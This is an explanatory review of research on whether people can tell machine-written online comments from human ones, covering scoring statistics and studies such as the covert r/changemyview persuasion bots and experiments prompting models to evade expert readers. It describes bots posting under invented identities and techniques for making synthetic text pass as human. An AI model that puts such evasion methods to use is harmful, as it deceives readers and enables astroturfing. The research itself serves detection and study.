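# Can human experts tell machine-written online comments from human ones, and what gives synthetic text away?

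## What the judges are asked and how their answers are scored

Human detection of machine-written text means judging, from the words alone, whether a person or a computer program wrote a text. Researchers have studied it with essays, news articles, poems and job applications as well as online comments. Comments are an awkward case because they are short and informal, regulars write them in their forum's slang, and readers often know nothing about the author except a username. Comments also matter politically, because anyone who can produce them cheaply can fake a crowd of supporters for a policy or a product, which is called astroturfing. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) point out in *When Detection Fails* that tools against disinformation do little about astroturfing, because the opinions in the fake comments need not be false.

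In the basic experiment, researchers mix comments that people wrote and posted (original comments) with comments that a language model wrote or rewrote (synthetic comments), then ask readers about each one. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of text, images and voices and found accuracies from 28% to 100%. Ramos did not average them because the studies differed so much in their designs, their judges and what they counted as an outcome. The percentages are hard to interpret without accounting for those differences.

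### Three ways to make a synthetic comment

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. After "thanks for the", it might rate "help" as likely and "helicopter" as very unlikely. According to Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025), it acquires these probabilities by learning to guess the next word in a great deal of text. It writes by sampling from the possible next words, so the same request can produce a different comment each time. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

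The simplest way to get a comment from such a model is to prompt it, which means typing an instruction and having the model write from scratch. Dawkins and her colleagues worked with Twitter posts on eleven divisive topics, including Brexit and abortion. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, describe the topic and stance of each human post. They then told several models to write a casual post from that description, without showing them the original wording at this stage.

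In rewriting, the model paraphrases an original comment. The opinion, the anecdote and perhaps the joke still come from a person, so a "synthetic" comment here is partly human. Researchers like the method because it pairs every synthetic comment with a human one on the same subject, so judges cannot succeed just by noticing that the machine prefers certain topics. Dawkins and colleagues also used it, in one version paraphrasing each post three times, but they doubt that a real campaign would bother to send the model three requests for a single post.

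Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training a finished model further on real comments, so that it picks up their length, spelling and habits. For the same study, the team fine-tuned four models on either 800 or 2,000 real posts, at a cost of between 3 cents and 26 dollars per model and in at most about three hours. A fine-tuned model still needs a prompt, so a study can combine fine-tuning with either of the other methods. A report that says only that its comments came from "GPT-4o" therefore omits how the model was prompted and whether it was fine-tuned.

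### Who wrote it, does it read well, does it belong?

Judges in these experiments may be asked about a comment's authorship (whether a person or a machine wrote it), its fluency (how natural and grammatical it reads, whoever wrote it), or its suitability (whether it could plausibly appear in the forum or thread it is meant for). Most experiments need only one or two of these judgements, but Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ValueScope*, asked the same judges for all three about Reddit comments.

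A comment's fluency, how well it fits a forum, and whether a person wrote it can vary independently. On a forum where people joke about losing money on shares, a misspelt half-sentence full of in-jokes would score badly on fluency but fit in perfectly, while a fluent, balanced paragraph on the merits of diversification would look absurd. A person, or a model with the right prompt, could have written either.

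Researchers have often failed to keep these questions separate, especially when asking about fluency. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reports a search for usable definitions of fluency, which found that machine translation studies almost never gave human judges a proper one and left them to their intuition. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) does contain a proper definition, which covers grammar, repetition, common usage and clear meaning, sentence by sentence. But the fluency scale in *ReSee* (2023), a study of dialogue systems, requires text to be "human-like" as well as grammatical and easy to understand to get the top score. Judges using that scale have to consider whether a human seems to have written the text when they rate its fluency, so a high score is weak evidence of either fluency or human authorship.

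The names for rated qualities are also inconsistent across the wider field. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a count of 204 differently named qualities rated across 165 papers on text generation, of which only 71 were distinct. Suitability usually goes by another name, and "appropriateness" is probably the closest. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats appropriateness and fluency as separate criteria.

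Of the three questions, only authorship has a right answer. The researchers know where each comment came from, so they can mark each judgment right or wrong. For fluency and suitability they have only the judges' opinions, and can at best check whether the judges agree with one another.

### Which experts?

"Expert" has at least two meanings in this literature. A domain expert knows the subject or the community under discussion. The studies in Ramos's review used surgeons, psychotherapists and poetry critics as domain experts; for online comments, the equivalent would be a long-standing member of the forum. A practised reader often works with text from language models, whatever the subject. The "experts" in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) are practised readers, freelancers who regularly use language models for writing and editing.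 Russell and colleagues deliberately chose test articles that required no specialised knowledge.

One person can be both kinds of expert, but a moderator might know exactly how the members of a chess forum write and have no idea how a chatbot writes. A finding about one kind of expert therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

Many studies use neither and instead recruit crowd workers, people who take on small paid tasks through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Dawkins and colleagues recruited 250 that way. Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, and for some purposes they are the right choice, since most forum readers are not relevant specialists either. But they may not read the texts properly. Russell and colleagues mention earlier work in which Mechanical Turk workers got through long texts in seconds, and they asked their own judges to explain every answer in writing partly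 to rule this out. If a crowd worker does badly, it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the task was hard or the worker rushed.

### Why missing half is not the same as guessing

In an invented example of the scoring, a judge reads 100 synthetic comments and 100 originals in random order, and labels 50 of the synthetic comments and 80 of the originals as human.

| | Judge says "machine" | Judge says "human" |
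|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic comments | 50 | 50 |
| 100 original comments | 20 | 80 |

The hit rate is the share of synthetic comments that the judge correctly calls machine-written, here 50%. The false alarm rate is the share of original comments that the judge wrongly calls machine-written, here 20%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 50 plus 80 out of 200, or 65%. (Russell and colleagues use the terms "true positive rate" and "false positive rate" for the first two.)

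The judge in this experiment missed half of the synthetic comments and wrongly labeled a fifth of the originals as machine-written. Someone tossing a coin would also miss about half of the synthetic comments, but would mislabel about half of the originals too. When a judge guesses, the answers are unrelated to the comments, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate come out about equal, at a level that depends on how often the judge says "machine". Both rates will be about 20% for someone who says "machine" at random to one comment in five, and zero for someone who always says "human". A hit rate therefore has no chance level of its own, and 50% could be good or worthless depending on the false alarm rate.

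Accuracy does have a chance level, which is 50% when half of the comments are synthetic. In such an evenly split test,

accuracy = 50% + (hit rate − false alarm rate) / 2,

so the 30-point gap in the example puts the judge 15 points above chance. Many studies report the gap in another form, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from a branch of psychology called signal detection theory. To compute it, one converts each rate into a position on a bell curve and takes the distance between the two positions. Zero means guessing; the invented judge scores about 0.84. A companion figure, the criterion c, measures which answer the judge leans towards. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a study with language models as the judges, a positive c means a leaning towards "human". For the invented judge c is about 0.42, so this is someone who can tell the difference to some extent and is slow to accuse.

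Several choices by the researchers can change these numbers even when the judges' ability stays the same. One is how to count unsure answers. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked people about their teammates in a text chat and offered "not sure" as a third answer. They included those answers in the total when calculating the hit rate, so an unsure answer about an AI teammate lowered the rate as much as a wrong one. Excluding the unsure answers would raise both the same people's hit rate and their false alarm rate.

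Researchers must also choose whether to score judges individually or as a panel. Russell and colleagues report both individual scores and a majority vote of five judges. If five judges each catch 70% of synthetic comments, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will catch about 84%. That is a valid result for the panel, but it overstates the skill of a typical member.

In a small sample, a gap between hits and false alarms can also arise by chance. If the invented test had only ten comments of each kind, the same percentages would give the judge five hits and two false alarms. A judge who said "machine" seven times at random would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten.

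A perfect score is not always possible either. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) considers an ideal detector with complete information about how often people and models produce each possible text. Even this detector makes mistakes when the same text could have come from either source. If people and models produce every text equally often, it can do no better than a coin toss, and it can be perfect only if they never produce the same text. Either could surely have written "Thanks, this helped!" On a test full of such comments, a low score would be due to the comments themselves, and more expertise would not raise it.

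### Agreement between judges

When several people judge the same comments, researchers usually report how far they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who ignored the comments entirely would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets it out, one subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides by the most that was left to achieve:

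kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose two judges each call 70 of the 200 comments machine-written, like the judge above. They would agree on 54.5% of the comments by chance (0.35 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65). If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.45. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two judges. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement and can handle missing answers and graded scales, such as those used to rate fluency.

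These figures can mislead when judges give nearly every comment the same label. If two judges each call only 5% of comments machine-written and agree on 92%, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.16. James describes this as the kappa paradox. Researchers also label ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" and "substantial", but the cut-offs are disputed.

Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. If five judges all believe that machines never swear, they will all label a comment containing swearing as human, even when a model wrote it. A majority vote does not correct this error, because all five make the same mistake.

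### From the test to the forum

Russell and colleagues gave their judges 30 human-written and 30 machine-written articles at a time, but there is no reason to expect an even split in a real forum. The base rate, which is the share of synthetic comments among all the comments being judged, greatly affects how likely an accusation is to be correct.

The hit rate and the false alarm rate do not depend on this share, because each covers only one kind of comment. In a thread of 1,000 comments, 100 of them synthetic, the invented judge, with rates of 50% and 20%, would correctly accuse 50 of the synthetic comments and wrongly accuse 180 of the 900 originals. Only 50 of the 230 accusations, about 22%, would be correct, and nearly four out of five accused commenters would have written their own comments. If half of the 1,000 comments were synthetic, the same judge would make 250 correct accusations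 and 100 wrong ones, so about 71% would be correct.

Even for much better judges, the share of flagged texts that are really machine-written also depends on how common machine-written text is. Schnell imagines a software detector that flags 95% of machine-written essays and only 5% of human ones. If half of the essays are machine-written, 95% of its flags are correct, but if only one in a hundred is, about 16% are.

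Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's ability here. In the thread with 100 synthetic comments, the invented judge is right about 770 of the 1,000 comments, so accuracy rises from 65% to 77% even though the judge is no better than before. Someone who called every comment human without reading any would score 90%.

All of this assumes that judges behave in the forum as they do in the test, which may well be false. A sensible reader who expects few synthetic comments should want stronger evidence before making an accusation. The models in *Represented but misread* were told in their prompts that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. For any given text, an ideal judge would put the odds on "machine" 16 times higher when told 80% than when told 20%. If human readers adjust in the same direction, they will make fewer false accusations in an ordinary forum than an evenly split test suggests,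 but they will also miss more synthetic comments.

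## The case that readers cannot tell

A single comment may not contain enough evidence to show who wrote it, which could explain the low scores in this literature. If so, even Schnell's ideal detector would often fail. This is a stronger claim than the well-documented finding that most people score near chance. Of the 30 studies Ramos reviewed, 17 reported no confidence that people could beat chance, and only two of 24 estimates for written text were clearly above 50%.

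One argument that readers cannot tell is that online comments are too short to contain much evidence. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, released SynthPAI, a collection of 7,823 synthetic comments in the style of Reddit. The median comment is 69 characters long, or roughly a dozen words. A writer has only one or two chances to fall into a recognisable habit in a comment that short, compared with hundreds in an essay.

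Human comments also vary so much that judges have no fixed human style to compare a suspect comment with. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, measured spelling on several Reddit forums. People misspelt about 2% of words on two forums where they mostly sought serious advice, and 21% elsewhere. A comment with no mistakes is therefore normal on some forums and slightly odd on others, and a model can imitate either style.

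Software also has trouble identifying machine-written comments. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) describes running an automatic detector, Fast-DetectGPT, on 223,775 comments. The detector could reliably recognise comments from only one language model, GPT-4o. Unlike a human reader's mistakes, its failures with the other models cannot be due to inattention.

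### One comment at a time

Yukhymenko and colleagues needed realistic comments for privacy research, so they created 300 fictional profiles, each with an age, a job, a city and a description of how such a person would write. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 then wrote comments as these characters in discussion threads and checked each draft against the character's style. One prompt specified a length of five to ten words. The researchers then read every comment and fixed 23 that contained gibberish, stray code or similar errors. One synthetic comment recommends game nights at home because it "saves so much cash plus its chill vibes all around", with no apostrophe in "its".

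The researchers recruited 40 crowd workers for the test, all native English speakers, through the website Clickworker. Each worker judged 50 comments from a pool of 500 synthetic ones and 500 originals from the forum AskReddit, and two workers judged each comment. The researchers later gave the same task to two language models.

| Judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
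| 40 crowd workers | 20.8% | 17.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 22.4% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32.6% | 25.5% | 53.4% |

The workers' hit rate was less than four percentage points above their false alarm rate, which gives a d′ of about 0.14. If all 2,000 answers were independent, guessing would produce a gap of that size about three times in a hundred. But each worker gave 50 answers, so the answers were not independent and the evidence for any skill is weaker than that.

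The workers also answered "human" 81% of the time, and the instructions may have encouraged that answer. The "yes, human" option described a post as authentic and readable as typical posts online, while the "no" option mentioned odd wording or other features unusual there. The options mixed who wrote a post with whether it fit in online, so a worker who suspected that a machine had written an ordinary comment had no obvious way to say so.

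Only three of the 40 workers reached 65%. If all 40 had guessed at random, fewer than one on average would have scored that high. One or two of the workers may have had some real ability, but 50 comments each are too few to tell.

Zheng and colleagues tested full Reddit posts, which are longer than comments. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, write posts using an invented profile and three real posts as examples. A second model then made the posts more informal and added typos until about 6% of words were misspelt, as on the real forums. In-house annotators judged 100 of these posts alongside 100 real ones, and correctly classified 52% of the synthetic posts.

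The 52% is the share of machine-written posts that the annotators correctly identified. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the annotators mistook human posts for machine-written ones. If they misjudged 10% of the human posts, for example, their overall accuracy was 71%.

The annotators then spent 20 to 30 minutes making each post more natural, and the faults they noted count against the idea that the evidence is missing, at least in posts of this length. Posts tended to end with two or three questions and an expression of thanks. The model might repeat "I'm tired of" dozens of times in one post, or describe the same student as both a first-year and a third-year. However, the annotators knew that a machine had written the posts, which makes faults much easier to find, and only 2% of the posts needed drastic changes.

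### Bots in political discussions

A reader on a real forum sees comments in a thread, and may see the same account several times. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame tried to reproduce this on a private server running Mastodon, a social network. They had 36 people and 30 bots discuss world politics together in three rounds of four days each. The bots were built from ten personas and three models (GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat). After each round, the human participants said which accounts they thought were bots. They were wrong 58% of the time, according to *AI Among Us*, the university's 2024 account of the experiment. The choice of model made little or no difference, though the researchers had expected Llama 2 to be the weakest.

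However, the researchers had assigned each person in this experiment a persona, in the same form as the bots' prompts. People playing an assigned character may well sound more like the bots than ordinary commenters would.

Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, then showed the resulting threads to 1,095 new participants, who could read but not reply. Each participant saw the opening post and first five replies of two threads, and ticked the replies they believed came from bots. They were right 42% of the time, the same as in the live discussion. Their main error was mistaking bots for people, with a reported false negative rate of 49%.

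Whether 42% accuracy is worse than guessing depends on how many of the replies came from bots. In the original collection, bots wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 responses, or 85%. If the selected replies had the same mix, someone who marked three in ten as bots at random would be right only 36% of the time, and someone who marked none would be right 15% of the time. The low accuracy may therefore largely reflect participants' reluctance to call anyone a bot in threads where most of the replies came from bots.

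Another result from the survey is better evidence that participants were guessing. Fifty-four participants classified all five replies correctly in one of their two threads, and two did so in both. If everyone had tossed a coin for each reply, about 66 would have done so in one thread and one in both.

Participants also rated how comfortable they felt reading the replies, on a scale from one to five. They were much less comfortable with replies they thought were written by bots, even when they had guessed correctly. Radivojevic and colleagues connect this to the "uncanny valley", the unease that people may feel at a robot that looks almost human. They conclude that readers can feel discomfort at synthetic text even though they are bad at identifying it.

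The order of the questions makes that doubtful. People gave these ratings just after deciding which replies came from bots, so those decisions may have caused the discomfort. Someone who dislikes bots in political debate will be uncomfortable with any reply they believe a bot wrote, even if a person wrote it. To show that the text itself causes unease, researchers would have to ask about comfort before mentioning bots, then compare the ratings for bot-written and human-written replies.

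### What readers notice when nobody asks

In all of these tests, the participants knew that machines had written some of the texts. Between November 2024 and March 2025, however, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted synthetic comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

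Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the experiment. In two of them, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the comments, and one of these two also used personal details about the original poster that another model had guessed from the poster's history. In the third, a fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote the comments. For each post the researchers generated 16 candidate replies, had a language model choose the best, checked it for harmful content and posted it after a delay, typically around 15 minutes.

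The American radio programme All Things Considered (2025) reported that the subjects ranged from whether pit bulls are more aggressive to whether living with one's parents could solve the housing crisis. Many of the comments included invented life stories. The forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team (2025), told users about the experiment in *META* on 26 April 2025 and listed some of the identities the bots had claimed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another bot that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after their release and found that 43% contained a first-person claim to such an identity.

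The Zurich researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments", and took this as confirmation that people find it hard to tell human from machine-written text. The comments suited the forum, where those that drew on personal details earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 3% for the usual human reply. But that doesn't show whether anyone recognised them as synthetic, and the users' silence is only weak evidence that nobody did.

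At least one user did recognise a bot. Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator, said on the podcast Community Signal that he had become interested in one of the accounts. He first suspected a foreign government's misinformation campaign, but the comments made no sense as one, and he "clearly identified" the account as a bot. He did not report it, so the researchers would have had no way of knowing about him, and there may have been others.

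Saying so in public could also have broken the rules. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to assure users that Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts under that announcement. A member who made the same accusation in an ordinary thread presumably risked having the comment removed. Users also never saw much of what some accounts wrote. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts within the first two weeks.

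Readers also had little reason to suspect any particular comment. By the researchers' account, the remaining bots posted 10 to 15 of the roughly 7,000 comments the forum received each day, or about 0.2%. Participants in a test, by contrast, know from the question that some comments are synthetic, and they lose nothing by voicing a faint suspicion.

A small experiment in Ramos's review suggests that a warning can make a large difference. Among 21 women in text conversations, those who knew that their partner might be a chatbot identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, and a conversation gives more evidence than a comment does, but the gap is in the expected direction. The silence on r/changemyview therefore shows that synthetic comments can pass without public complaint, which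 is what matters to someone running a covert campaign. It is not evidence of how the same users would have answered if asked directly.

Brevity cannot explain readers' silence either, since the median comment in the archive was 226 words long, well over ten times the length of a typical SynthPAI comment. The archive as a whole does look different from human writing. Jaidka and Ahmed found disagreement or correction in 93% of the comments and appeals to outside sources, such as laws or research, in 75%. In earlier samples of human arguments from the forum, most comments contained no claim to authority. A language model did the labelling, and the human figures come from other threads, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Someone reading a single comment also cannot see how often its features recur across 1,500 others.

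### Would better readers have done better?

The usual objection to these results is that crowd workers rush and have little experience of machine-written text. The study designs address the rushing better than the inexperience.

Yukhymenko and colleagues expected their task to take 25 to 30 minutes, or at least half a minute per comment. That is plenty for a dozen words, though it is a planned time rather than a measured one. Radivojevic's participants took a median of about six minutes for two short threads and a few further questions, which is fast, but not unreasonably so. Zheng's annotators were paid students on the project, so the usual worries about anonymous online workers apply less to them, but their result is largely inconclusive without a false alarm rate.

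The strongest reply to the charge of haste is probably that GPT-4 and Llama 3 scored only 53% on the SynthPAI comments. That reply is weaker now that *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that current models can tell from a single text whether its author is human or AI. If this holds even for comments of a dozen words, the SynthPAI comments did contain evidence of who wrote them, and the two models failed in 2024 because they were poor judges.

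None of these experiments selected people for their experience with language models, so they cannot show that experience doesn't help. Russell and colleagues' panel of five practised readers was nearly always right, though it judged whole articles. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found readers at chance but also found an apparent benefit from expertise. The study used a platform called JudgeGPT to collect 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants. The texts were news fragments, not comments, and six models wrote the synthetic ones: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Participants rated each text by moving a slider between "certainly machine" and "certainly human". Their average ratings for human and synthetic texts were almost the same, and texts from all six models scored close to the middle of the scale.

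Yet participants who said they were more familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately (r = .35). Familiarity was associated with about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Loth and colleagues call this familiarity "domain expertise", but participants rated it themselves, and it need not involve any practice with language models.

A more serious problem with the correlation is that about 98% of the fragments were synthetic, so anyone inclined to answer "machine" would score well without being able to tell the difference. People who know a lot about fake news may simply be more suspicious. The imbalance also weakens the main result. If participants saw the fragments in proportion, only about 46 judgements concerned human writing, which is enough to rule out a large difference between the two kinds of text but not a modest one. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 2,318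 judgements come to about two per person, but Loth and colleagues say that everyone made at least five. I would not put much weight on this study for either side of the argument.

### Old models and newer ones

GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 are now several generations old, so the results from 2024 are mainly of historical interest. More capable models are not necessarily harder to detect. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports that people choosing between a human conversation and a synthetic one failed to identify the human one in 39% of cases, and that Llama 3 70B was harder to distinguish from people than GPT-4o was. Readers have also had more time to get used to machine-written text.

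The most recent test on Reddit comments comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate individual Reddit users, and recruited 360 people for a study that covered both Reddit and chatbot conversations. For each Reddit item, participants saw some of a user's earlier comments and two replies to the same thread, one real and one synthetic, and picked the one they thought the user had written. This design avoids the bias towards answering "human" that complicates the SynthPAI results, because one of the two replies is always synthetic. Participants chose the synthetic reply 50% and 52% of the time against the two most heavily trained versions of the model, so they did no better than chance. Against a version with only ordinary fine-tuning, they chose it 41% of the time, which is somewhat better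 than chance.

This is the best recent support for the view that readers cannot tell, because participants had more than a single comment to go on and still failed. But they found the Reddit material harder to judge than the chatbot conversations, and Wang and colleagues cautiously treat the human results as a check on broad trends.

None of these human tests used a frontier model released in 2026. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5, from 2025, but had its replies judged only by another language model, not by human readers. That model rated them little more human-like than the small model's replies before training. GPT-5 tended to write long, heavily hedged replies that sounded like an assistant. Someone who asks a powerful chatbot for a comment may therefore be easier to catch than someone who trains a much smaller model to write comments.

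## The case that practised readers can tell

Russell and colleagues chose readers for their experience with language models, and a panel of five misjudged only one of 300 articles. Most of the case that people can recognise machine-written text rests on this study. Its synthetic articles came from three 2024 models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro.

### Five readers, 300 articles

The team collected 150 non-fiction articles, mostly under 1,000 words, from eight American publications including the New York Times and National Geographic. A language model then wrote an article on the same topic as each one, using the original's title, subtitle, publication and approximate length, but not its text. The readers never saw the titles, which would have shown which articles were paired.

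Each of the five batches contained 30 human-written and 30 synthetic articles. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic articles in the first batch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. GPT-4o wrote those in the third and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence, a common way to evade detection software. The synthetic articles in the last two batches came from o1-Pro, a model released during the study that reasons at length before it answers. For the fifth batch, it also had detailed instructions for sounding human. Readers marked each article as human or machine-written, rated their confidence from one to five, highlighted the passages that influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They completed roughly eight to twelve articles an hour.

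Four people with little or no experience of using language models for writing judged the first batch. They labelled 56.7% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human-written ones as machine-written, so they did little better than guessing, although their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. On the same articles, the five practised readers applied that label to 92.7% of the machine-written ones and 3.3% of the human-written ones, and their average confidence was only a little higher, at 4.39. (One table in the paper gives 4.0% instead of 3.3%, but the individual readers' figures average 3.3%.)

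Of the four who failed, one was a writer, another was an English tutor, copywriter and author, and a third worked in finance and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day, though not for writing. Apparently neither writing for a living nor using chatbots daily is enough. The five practised readers combined the two. Four wrote or edited for a living, the fifth taught languages, and all used language models at least weekly. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but "experience with AI" is probably too vague a description of what the successful readers had.

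### The readers behind the vote

The figure of one error in 300 comes from the readers' majority vote. Individual readers did less well, and one failed badly. The table gives their hit rates for each batch and their false alarm rates across all five batches.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, humanised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6.7% |
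| 2 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 0% |

Reader 3 identified every Claude article, but then only five of the 30 by o1-Pro and none of the humanised ones. This reader took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, and these are common in o1-Pro's articles. Reader 2 identified only 80% of Claude's articles and mislabelled nine of the 30 human articles in that batch as machine-written. This reader relied heavily on the stock vocabulary of AI writing and had never used Claude. But three others who had never used Claude identified at least 96.7% of its articles, so experience with one company's model often carries over to another's.

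A majority vote corrects individual readers' mistakes when they fall on different articles. In the humanised batch, reader 3 called every synthetic article human, so the panel needed three correct votes from the other four readers. If those readers' mistakes had been unrelated, the panel would have missed about one article, but it missed none. Voting removed false alarms in the same way. Reader 1 wrongly accused seven of the 30 human authors in that batch, but readers 4 and 5 accused nobody, so the panel could have wrongly accused an author only if readers 1, 2 and 3 had all accused the same one.

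The vote failed once, on an article that o1-Pro wrote about a telescope that might find a ninth planet. The three readers who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few clues in either to call it machine-written.

Someone reading a forum alone has no panel to rely on, so the average individual score is fairer to compare with the crowd workers' scores. Over all five batches, the average practised reader had a hit rate of 87% and a false alarm rate of 5.6%. About 91% of verdicts were therefore correct, which is still far above the crowd workers' scores.

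### What they noticed

The two groups often looked at the same features and drew opposite conclusions. Unpractised readers took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of a machine, whereas practised readers knew the specific words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Unpractised readers expected people to write more grammatically than machines, while practised readers expected the reverse. Unpractised readers also attributed neutral prose to machines, which produced many false alarms because journalists are supposed to sound neutral.

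The practised readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar and originality in about a quarter each. Each reader also had a speciality. Only reader 1 noticed that the models kept giving invented people the same names. Someone called Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles. Reader 4 concentrated on how an article flowed, and reader 5 on whether the quotations sounded like speech. These differences help explain why the vote worked so well, because readers who use different clues are less likely to make the same mistake.

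The humanised batch tested whether a model could evade these readers if it knew what they looked for. The team paid each reader $45 to write down their clues, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to write articles that would get past a reader who was using it. Four of the five readers still caught between 87% and 100% of these articles, but they were much less sure of themselves and gave 15% of their verdicts the lowest confidence rating. The model had removed some signs and left or created others. For example, it named real people instead of inventing people with names like Emily, but it attached "Dr." or "Prof." to the names more often than journalists do.

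The guidebook also did little to help GPT-4o, which caught only one of the 30 humanised articles when told to explain its reasoning. The guidebook's list of telltale signs apparently leaves out some of what experienced readers know. *Frontier models need only one text* suggests, however, that current models would do far better.

### Practice or selection?

The title of the paper attributes the skill to frequent use of ChatGPT, but the way the readers were recruited allows other explanations. In a pilot with five people, only one did well, and that person edited machine-written text every day. The team then recruited ten more people who used language models often, had edited their output and worked as writers or editors. Each judged five difficult articles, each of which at most two pilot readers had got right. Five of the ten scored at least four out of five and went on to the rest of the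 first batch, where they needed 54 correct answers out of 60. Four qualified, including Reader 3, who scored exactly 54 and later failed on o1-Pro.

The high scores on the first batch are therefore partly a result of the entry requirement. The other four batches are a fairer test, because the team had already chosen the panel and gave it no feedback. On those batches the panel still averaged a hit rate of about 86% and a false alarm rate of about 6%, so the skill is real. But only five of eleven people with the right background made it onto the panel. The five-question filter was crude, since a reader who could get 70% of such hard articles right would fail it almost half the time. The study shows that one can find very good readers among people who edit machine-written text, but it does not show how common they are in that group or that practice made them good.

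Natural ability may be part of the explanation. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) found that fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, strongly predicted how well people told human-written texts from machine-written ones. Empathy did not predict it.

An experiment with feedback gives better evidence about learning. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech readers pairs of texts of about 100 words, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. Readers who were told after each pair whether they had chosen correctly got 65.1% right, compared with 55.4% for those who were not told. How often people used AI made no difference. That counts against the simplest version of Russell's explanation but fits the case of the finance worker who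 used chatbots daily and was among the four who failed.

Seeing a lot of machine-written text does not seem to be enough by itself to teach people to recognise it. *TURING* (2026) reports on 214 people who judged 500 texts in ten genres. They were right about 59% of the time and improved too little to matter as they went along. The accuracy of Loth and colleagues' participants even fell after about 30 items, perhaps because they were tired. An editor of chatbot drafts may differ from these readers because the editor always knows where the text came from, and so has in effect spent months studying labelled examples.

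If so, teaching should help, though the results are uneven. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, a 2020 model, only to about 55%. Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas had more success in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026). They gave one student a standard scheme for analysing the introductions of research articles, in which the writer describes a field, points out a gap in it and then presents the new study. They also gave the student a summary of how models and people use these steps differently. For instance, models almost always include all three, while 28% of the human authors left one out.

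The student then judged 60 original introductions from linguistics journals and 60 that Claude Opus 4.8, a recent model, had written for the same papers. The hit rate was 90% and the false alarm rate was 10%. The student cited the argument's structure as a reason for 118 of the 120 verdicts and the writing style for only 15.

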